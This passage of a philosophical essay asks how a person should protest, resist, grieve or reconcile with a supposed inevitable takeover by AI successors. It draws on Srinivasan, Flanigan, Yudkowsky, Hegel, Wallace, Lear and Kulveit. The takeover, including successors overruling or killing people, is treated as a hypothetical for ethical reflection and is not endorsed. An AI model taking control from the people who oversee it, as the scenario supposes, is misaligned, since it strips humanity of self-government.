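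An engineer at Ines's company might face a milder version of Bonhoeffer's choice. She can resign in public, or she can stay, say nothing and run the tests that show whether the successors care about people. If her tests could lead to kinder successors, resigning would end her involvement but leave other people worse off. If nothing she does inside the company makes any difference, that objection disappears and the case for leaving is stronger. Marta never worked there, so she has less to dissociate herself from, but she can still refuse to let anyone count her silence as agreement.

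### Anger that makes things worse

In 1965, the writer James Baldwin told the Cambridge Union what slavery and racism had done to Black Americans. His opponent, the conservative journalist William F. Buckley, didn't dispute this, but asked what good it would do to dwell on it. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, uses the term "counterproductivity critique" for the advice to avoid anger because it backfires. She grants, for the sake of argument, that anger generally makes things worse, and asks whether it can still be apt.

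In one of her examples, an unfaithful lover says that you shouldn't be angry because your anger will only make him cheat more. He may be right about the effect, but he ignores whether his betrayal merits anger, and that gives you something else to be angry about.

Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. A woman might recognise every injustice and do everything duty requires of her, but feel nothing. Srinivasan doesn't think this woman has done wrong, but thinks something is missing in her. Anger also calls other people to recognise an injustice, which is much of what Marta is doing with her placard.

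Srinivasan doesn't conclude that people should always be angry, since they can sometimes do more good by giving up their anger. But she thinks giving it up is a real sacrifice, and that critics have to explain why prudence should always take priority. She calls it "affective injustice" when victims have to choose between apt anger and improving their situation.

If prevention is impossible, Marta's anger can't hinder it. Her anger could still do damage, for instance if the company stopped publishing its test results because each report brought an angry crowd. But she should also consider who is telling her that protest is useless. In the interview *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2026), Srinivasan says that complaints about counterproductive protest are often disguised attempts to suppress it, and that anger backfires most often when no organised movement directs it.

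Anger is apt only if there is a genuine moral violation, the angry person knows about it and is angry because of it, and the anger is in proportion. Disappointment requires only that things are not as one wished. So if replacement involves no violation, people may have reason to be sad about it but no reason to be angry.

In the interview, Srinivasan gives the example of Trump voters who are angry at losing a traditional, racially homogeneous America, to which she says nobody is entitled. Marta can be angry without claiming that humans were entitled to run the world forever, which a defender of replacement might likewise deny. If Ines's company lied to Marta about what it was building, she needs only to have been entitled to the truth.

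### When futile resistance hurts someone

Marta's placard harms nobody, so it needs little justification. She would need much more if she injured a guard.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains the difficulty with an example adapted from the philosopher Daniel Statman. Gunmen have surrounded Wayne's shelter and are going to kill him. He could shoot one or two of them with his last bullets, but this wouldn't save him. We normally think that people may harm an attacker only if the harm is necessary to avert the threat, and a harm that cannot avert a threat cannot be necessary for averting it. It seems to follow that Wayne must let the gunmen kill him without a fight. In his 2008 paper on this "success condition" for self-defence, Statman says that a theory with this implication seems to refute itself.

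Statman's solution is that the gunmen also threaten Wayne's honour by treating him as a mere object. By shooting back, Wayne can defend his honour even though he can't save his life, so his resistance meets the success condition.

Flanigan doubts that honour can justify so much. Statman himself regards threats to honour as comparatively minor, which suggests that they justify only minor harms. He therefore proposes that when resistance is futile, the physical threat, rather than the threat to honour, determines how much force is permitted. He admits that this is odd.

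Helen Frowe avoids the oddity by holding that attacks on a person's moral standing can be very serious in themselves. Flanigan objects that ordinary assaults would then justify more force than we thought. Suppose a beating has a seriousness of 7, the attack on the victim's standing adds 3, and killing the attacker is proportionate at 10 or above. The victim would then be justified in killing him if that were her only means of defence, even though the beating alone would not justify it.

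Flanigan thinks that futile resistance is a way of saying "no" rather than a form of defence. When Frederick Douglass was a slave, he told the slave-breaker Covey that he would resist "come what might", because Covey had treated him like a brute. Flanigan argues that such resistance is justified when it is a fitting response to the wrong, which means that it targets whoever is responsible and is forceful enough to answer what was done without being excessive. *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (Blog of the APA, 2025) applies this to the Jews of the Warsaw ghetto, who fought in 1943 after learning that the Nazis planned to kill them all. Peaceful protest would hardly have been an adequate response. But victims who stay quiet to avoid further harm do nothing wrong, because resistance can be fitting without being a duty.

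These conditions rule out most of the harm people might do in protest against AI. A guard doesn't decide what his company builds, so attacking him would target the wrong person. And if Marta believes nothing can stop the successors, she can't excuse injuring him by saying she was trying to save humanity.

It also matters who bears the risk. *Against the Odds* (Blog of the APA, 2024) asks why it would be immoral, and not just unwise, for a small country to resist a powerful invader. It points out that we admire the courage of a weak person who stands up to a stronger attacker. But that person risks only his own life, while a government that fights on risks its conscripts' lives. Marta may decide to lose her own savings over a protest, but she would need a better reason to risk her neighbours'.

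### Protesting at an outcome and protesting at conduct

Flanigan's condition about responsibility creates a problem for protest against replacement itself. Flanigan says that shouting into the void may be cathartic or poetic but isn't fitting protest. For protest to be fitting, the person responsible doesn't have to listen, though it probably matters that he could.

If "ought" implies "can" and nobody was ever able to prevent replacement, then nobody did wrong by failing to prevent it. If Marta told anyone "You should have saved us", her accusation would be false. She could still say in public that something terrible was happening, but this would be more a lament than a protest. If people's earlier choices made replacement unavoidable, she could protest against those choices.

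Companies still control how they behave in the meantime. Suppose Ines's company skips six months of safety tests to launch before a rival, then tells regulators that it ran them. Suppose it also drains a town's reservoir to cool its computers, although it could afford to bring water from elsewhere. The company could have run the tests, told the truth and left the reservoir alone, even if none of this would have kept humanity in charge. Marta can therefore accuse it of haste, deception and needless harm without taking a position on whether replacement was avoidable.

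Even if the change can't be voluntary, as Sutton wants it to be, the company could still ask people about whatever remains open, such as which decisions AI systems take over first or whether a town may keep its own court. If it could easily ask and doesn't, it treats people as though their wishes didn't count, and Boxill's argument from self-respect then applies to Marta after all.

It may therefore matter what she writes on her placard. Nobody can meet the demand "Humanity must stay in control", but Ines could meet the demand "Publish the test results" this afternoon, and might do so. Protest about conduct therefore need not be futile when prevention is impossible. The lawsuit of November 2026 combines a complaint about conduct with an attempt at prevention.

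After a takeover, people might also protest to the successors. This would make sense, but only if the successors could understand a moral demand and act on it.

### Almost no hope, and none

Flanigan gives several examples of protests that were worthwhile although they largely failed. The White Rose group distributed anti-Nazi pamphlets in Munich in 1942, and its members were killed for it. In 1989, an unknown man stood in front of a line of tanks in Tiananmen Square. But Flanigan doesn't deny that these protesters hoped for a better future, and their success was only unlikely, not impossible. Someone can admire them and still wonder whether to protest against something that is certain to happen.

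Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a post on April Fool's Day 2022 about how people should act when failure is nearly certain. Only its title, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", and one of its answers were jokes. According to a critical reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky thinks humanity is very likely doomed because making AI safe is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. He thinks people should still maximise the "log odds" of humanity's survival, and that they can do this by trying to die with dignity.

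If p is the probability of survival, the log odds, measured in bits, are

log₂(p / (1 − p)).

Raising the probability of survival from 1% to 2% adds about 1 bit of log odds, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.06 bits. On this scale, a small improvement counts for a lot when survival is very unlikely. But the scale doesn't change which plan is best, because a plan with a higher probability of survival also has higher log odds.

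The "death with dignity" framing may affect whether people keep working. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* observes that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, lying in bed depressed or spending their salaries on short-term pleasures instead of doing whatever has the best chance of working. Dignity gives them a goal they can make progress towards even if humanity probably won't survive. The critical reply calls this goal depressing and prefers the card players' advice to "play to your outs", which means looking for the cards that could still win the game and playing as if they will come. Under either slogan, the aim is still for humanity to survive.

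If survival is strictly impossible, Yudkowsky's advice can't recommend one act over another, because the log odds of survival have no finite value and no plan can improve them. The reasons that Boxill, Hill and Srinivasan give would still apply, because they don't depend on any chance of success.

Treating a tiny chance as none would be a serious mistake. When eight billion lives are at stake, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% saves as many lives on average as rescuing 80 million people for certain. Someone who rounded 1% down to zero might give up trying to improve the odds and devote herself to symbolic protest.

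Yudkowsky has since argued for preventing the disaster. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to stop anyone from building it. A comment on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser* says the institute had never tried anything like the book and its publicity before. As the "if" in the book's title suggests, the proposal assumes that superintelligence is avoidable, since a treaty would be pointless if someone were bound to build it anyway.

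## Reconciliation with a future one still judges worse

Marta may eventually put her placard away. Her friends will say that she has accepted what is coming, and they could mean any of four things:

1. She believes that AI will replace humanity.
2. She has stopped struggling against it.
3. She is at peace with it.
4. She thinks it is good.

Someone can believe an outcome is coming, stop resisting it and be at peace with it without judging it good. Suppose the government is going to flood a farmer's valley to make a reservoir. He believes it once the surveyors arrive, though it appals him. He stops writing to the newspapers to protest because he needs the time to find another farm. A year later he sleeps well and can walk round his orchard without bitterness. He can still think the reservoir is a terrible idea.

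Approval doesn't imply the other three either. The minister may think the reservoir is an excellent idea but doubt that parliament will ever pay for it. A mother may be sure that her son is right to emigrate and still cry for weeks.

The farmer can be calm about losing the valley and still mean it when he says the loss is terrible. He may be calm because he has said goodbye to the valley, has done what he could to save it and has other things to care about. Some dying people reach a similar calm without thinking it good that their children will lose a parent.

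### At home in an imperfect world

Hardimon (1994), in *The anatomy of the project*, a chapter of *Hegel's Social Philosophy*, says that the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel aimed to reconcile his contemporaries to the modern social world. This required more than calm, since it meant overcoming their alienation and being at home in that world.

This is different from resignation. *Reconciliation* (2014), an entry in a lexicon of the political philosopher John Rawls's ideas, explains that people might resign themselves to institutions that seem seriously deficient once they learn that no one can expect better. To be reconciled, they must see that the institutions are necessary for freedom. Inevitability therefore gives people at most a reason for resignation.

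Reconciled people endorse their social world despite its flaws, with some melancholy. They don't have to think that "everything is wonderful", as Hardimon puts it (quoted in Brooks, *More than Recognition*). Hardimon (1994), in *Divorce, war, and poverty*, discusses three of the flaws. Marriage promises permanence, for example, and divorce seems to break that promise. Hegel's answer starts from the claim that marriage is essentially a union of feeling. Feelings can end, so perhaps anyone who wants such a union has to live with that risk.

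Poverty worried Hegel more, because he thought it could produce a "rabble" of people who inwardly rebel against society. Brooks points out that very rich people can belong to the rabble too, if they think society's rules are only for others. He concludes that the underlying problem is alienation, not lack of money, and he doubts that endorsement alone can cure it. Many people approve of democracy but feel so cut off from political decisions that they don't vote. Brooks thinks reconciled people must also be convinced that they have a stake in their society, and that those with a stake in an outcome should have a say in it.

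Feeling at home is not enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on alienation uses Hardimon's distinction between subjective alienation, a feeling of estrangement, and objective alienation, which prevents people from realising themselves whether or not they feel it. Hegel thought the modern world was already a home and people only needed to recognise it as one, whereas Karl Marx thought it was not a home and people needed to change it. Herbert Marcuse, a later critic of capitalism, feared that people had become content in a world that still wasn't a home.

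### What a successor world would have to offer

On Hegel's view, the modern world is a home because people can realise themselves in it as family members, economic agents and citizens. If AI successors took permanent control but treated people kindly, could their world be a home too?

Family life might go on much as before. Work would be a bigger problem if the successors did everything better than people and paid everyone a generous pension. Hegel objected to handouts from the rich because he thought they could undermine the honour people gain from supporting themselves, and a pension from the successors might do this to everyone. People could still nurse the dying or play in a band, and this could give them the honour Hegel had in mind if others really wanted a human to do it.

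Citizenship is the hardest condition to meet, because people would have lost control over their future for good. The successors might let them run their own towns, but the town councils would govern only by permission, because the successors could overrule them at any time. A defender of the successors could answer that an ordinary voter has almost no influence today, and many voters still feel at home. But today's voters can dismiss a government if enough of them agree, while no number of people could dismiss the successors.

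How much this matters depends on what people need. In the encyclopedia entry's example, two theorists, Katerina and Laura, study the same individualistic society. Katerina thinks cooperation is part of human nature, so she concludes that the society alienates its members. Laura disagrees on both points. Similarly, anyone who thinks people need to govern themselves will deny that they could be at home under even the kindest successors. Rahel Jaeggi avoids theories of human nature and asks whether people can experience their actions and projects as their own. A woman who chose her own friends, religion and hobbies might do so even if she had no say in how the power stations were run.

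So a successor world might be a home for people if it left them some work that others valued and some decisions that the successors would never take back. It could still be worse than a world in which humanity ran its own affairs, just as a family can be at home in a new house and still think the one they lost in a fire was better.

If the successors offered people none of this, Hegel's kind of reconciliation would be a mistake, though people might still find some peace. Nancy Stanlick, writing about victims whose wounds never heal, argues for reconciliation "with, but not to, harm", which seems closer to the farmer's calm than to Hegel's endorsement. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to be at home.

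### Loving whatever happens

Friedrich Nietzsche asks people to affirm their fate whether or not it meets any such conditions. In *Ecce Homo*, he says greatness lies in wanting nothing to be different and loving what is necessary instead of merely bearing it. He calls this *amor fati*, the love of fate.

If Marta took this advice, she would have to love the takeover, but also the Fridays she spent protesting against it, since both are part of her fate. If governments had signed a treaty and kept humanity in charge, she would have had to love that instead. So she can't use love of fate to judge which of the two futures is better.

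A follower of Nietzsche could reply that loving one's fate is an achievement of character, not a comparison of outcomes. That is a fair reply, but it means Marta could love her fate and still judge that another would have been better. Loving one's fate is also a lot to ask of a father whose children the successors have killed.

### Attachment to what came later

R. Jay Wallace's *The View from Here* (2013) describes a more ordinary way people come to affirm what they once opposed. Thomas Nagel's review in the *London Review of Books* retells the book's example of a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child she can't look after properly. She should have waited, but she loves the child and the child is glad to be alive, so neither of them can wish she had.

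Wallace calls this the "affirmation dynamic". If we are unconditionally attached to a person or a project, we are committed to affirming whatever it depended on, so we can't regret those things on balance. Some attachments are only conditional. Wallace might celebrate the firefighter who saved his children from a fire and deeply regret his own carelessness in starting it, because he would much rather there had been no fire and no rescue.

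The girl born in 2060 may owe her life to the takeover, so she could be unconditionally attached to something that depended on it. Her uncle just likes the successors' hospitals. He would presumably rather have had the hospitals without the takeover, so he can still regret it.

Even if the girl can't regret the takeover, the people who caused it may still have been unjustified. Suppose a friend breaks his promise to drive you to the airport, and the plane you miss crashes. You can't regret that he broke his promise, but Wallace says he should have kept it. Wallace also thinks that a deaf man whose life is built around being deaf may be glad of his deafness and yet have no reason to choose it for his children. Similarly, the girl could be glad of the takeover and still advise any other civilisation never to allow one.

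Wallace extends this reasoning to the worst events in history. The ancestors of anyone we love might never have met without some war or famine, so loving that person may commit us to affirming such events. He suggests that this is the truth in Nietzsche's idea of eternal recurrence, on which everything that has happened will happen again without end. Since we can't wholeheartedly affirm these events, Wallace thinks we should feel "deep ambivalence" about our lives. Nagel finds this extravagant and proposes a "statute of limitations" that would let us take the distant past as given.

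According to the abstract of *Can We Intend the Past*, Wallace holds that love involves something like a willingness to bring about whatever the loved thing needed in order to exist. This seems too strong, because the girl can love her life and know what harm it depended on without being willing to do anything similar to other people.

### Whether the successors could regret replacing us

The successors would exist only because people built them. If they were capable of attitudes and attached to their own lives, Wallace's reasoning implies that they couldn't regret having been built. But building them and letting them take over are different events. A system switched on in 2038 that took control in 2040 would have existed without the takeover, so it could wish it had left people in charge. Successors designed after 2040 would be more like the girl born in 2060.

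Wallace also asks whether anyone still has a complaint. He thinks the painter who abandoned his family for his art should be deeply ambivalent about having done so, even if he becomes a great artist, because the people he wronged still have claims on him. The young mother doesn't have this reason for ambivalence, because the only person with a complaint was her child, who is glad to have been born. Successors who shared the world with people they had pushed aside would be like the painter, however splendid their civilisation.

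If the successors had killed everyone, nobody would be left to complain, but it would be perverse if this made it easier for the successors to be glad. Wallace could answer that the child's complaint loses its force when she prefers the life she was given, and the dead never came to prefer what happened to them. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues more generally that a wrong shouldn't stop counting in our present judgement just because it is past.

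The successors' lack of regret would be poor evidence that the replacement was good, because on Wallace's account we should expect those attached to the results of a wrong to struggle to regret it. If they did regret it, that would be better evidence that something had gone wrong, since they would have a strong motive not to.

The same review criticises Wallace for neglecting repair, since people who fight injustice today aren't trying to change the past. Regretful successors could also attempt repair by handing some decisions back. If they handed back enough, the loss of control would turn out to have been temporary.

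### Hope after the buffalo

In the late nineteenth century, the United States pressed the Crow, a people of the western plains, to give up hunting and war and move to a reservation. Their chief, Plenty Coups, later said that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and that "after this nothing happened". In *Radical Hope* (2006), Jonathan Lear asks what Plenty Coups could have meant if he was saying something true.

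A Crow warrior won honour by planting a stick in the ground in front of an enemy and defending that line to the death. Once war between tribes ended, a Crow man couldn't even try to do this and fail. Lear compares two reasons why someone might be unable to order a buffalo burger. The restaurant may have run out because the last buffalo is dead, or there may no longer be any restaurants, in which case nothing a person does could count as ordering.

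Some human activities might disappear in the second way if AI took control. People could still print and count ballot papers, but if the winner had nothing to decide, they would only be acting out an election. Taylor thinks people in modern societies are less exposed than the Crow were, because a violinist who could no longer play concerts could still be a wife, a campaigner or a member of a church. For the Crow, war was bound up with religion, names, dancing and marriage. One Crow woman said she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

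Plenty Coups found guidance in a dream, which foretold that the old way of life would end but that the Crow could survive if they learned from others, as the chickadee does by listening. Lear calls his attitude "radical hope", hope for something good that people don't yet have the concepts to understand. Plenty Coups led his people into farming, urged the young to go to university and took delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep control of large territories. The Sioux chief Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government, and Lear says both men deserve respect.

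In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear describes Plenty Coups as a man who acknowledged the devastation and refused to give in to despair. Lear also recalls a Chicago celebration of an exhibition by the Crow curator Nina Sanders, who had struggled for a year over how to present her people's history. A tribal leader told her that she had "counted coups", the old phrase for a warrior's brave deeds. Plenty Coups could never have imagined this use of the phrase. Nobody has to conclude from this that the Crow were better off without the buffalo, or that the government treated them well.

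Taylor observes that people can hope only for what is uncertain. Someone who is sure AI will take control can't hope to prevent it, but she can be very unsure what people will find to live for afterwards, so she can hope they will find something. To keep this hope from becoming wishful thinking, she would have to watch what the successors did, as Plenty Coups watched a government he never wholly trusted.

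Her position would be worse than Plenty Coups's in two ways. He told young people that if they learned what the white man knew, the white man could never oppress them again, but people can't expect to catch up with a superintelligence through education. The Crow also survived as a people, whereas if humanity died out, nobody would be left to find a new way of living.

### Mind children

In a passage quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec says he is less alarmed than many people because he regards future machines as our "mind children", built in our image, and as "ourselves in more potent form".

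The claim that the machines would be ourselves is different from the claim that they would be our children. If they really were ourselves, nobody would have replaced us, and there would be no loss to console anyone for. But children are different people from their parents, however alike they are. When a woman dies, her friends still miss her, even if her daughter is much like her and more talented.

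Children can nevertheless be a great consolation. A dying carpenter may be comforted that his son will run the workshop, and people could likewise take comfort in successors who would continue human science or remember human songs. The carpenter would feel less comfort if his son had locked him out while he could still work. If the successors took control against people's wishes, thinking of them as children might make it worse, because people expect better from their children than from strangers.

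Sutton thinks we can choose whether to see the successors as our offspring. Perhaps we can, as a couple can choose to adopt a child. But our choice wouldn't determine how the successors treat us, and it wouldn't bring back anyone we had lost.

### Views that spread because they comfort

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit lists "AIs as our children" among the ideas that people use to build approving views of succession. He argues that people constantly recombine ideas and pass them on, and that the ones that relieve distress tend to catch on. Besides AI developers' wish to be heroes and their sadness at becoming obsolete, he mentions the dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side of history and the habit of equating technology with progress. A story in which AI developers are bringing about a good and inevitable future eases the sadness and dread, satisfies both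 wishes and fits the habit.

Kulveit's essay names other beliefs that would bring relief, such as that the risk is low, or that it is better if the good guys build AI first. So the need for relief doesn't explain why some people come to favour succession in particular. One reader objected that most people who favour succession never feel the distress, because they have always assumed that progress is good. Kulveit has no data that would settle this. Researchers could ask AI developers how distressed they were before and after they came to approve of succession. Finding that approval is more common inside AI companies wouldn't be enough, because people who approve may be more likely to work there.

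If Kulveit is right, we should give less weight to how many people hold the view. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the likely successors would be good, and an engineer you respect tells you that they would be. How far this should move you depends on how much likelier she is to say it if it is true:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance she says it if true ÷ chance she says it if false).

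If the two chances are 60% and 10%, her opinion is strong evidence, and your 20% should rise to 60%. If the wish for relief makes her more likely to say it in either case, so that the chances are 75% and 50%, your 20% should rise only to about 27%. If she would be equally likely to say it either way, your 20% shouldn't change.

It shouldn't fall below 20% either, since a comforting belief can still be true. Kulveit thinks that views approving of succession are false and dangerous, but his explanation deliberately leaves out whether they are true, so he needs other arguments to show that they are false. The comfort that anyone takes in Shiller's case for stepping aside, for instance, makes that case neither stronger nor weaker. Kulveit also told one reader that he has similar concerns about how pessimism about AI spreads.

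Kulveit's explanation suggests how being at peace with replacement could turn into approving of it. A developer who badly wants to stop feeling afraid may find that the quickest way is to believe the successors will be good. Kulveit recommends noticing this pull and dealing with the tension by spending time in nature or sitting with the feeling. Either can calm the developer without changing their mind about the successors.
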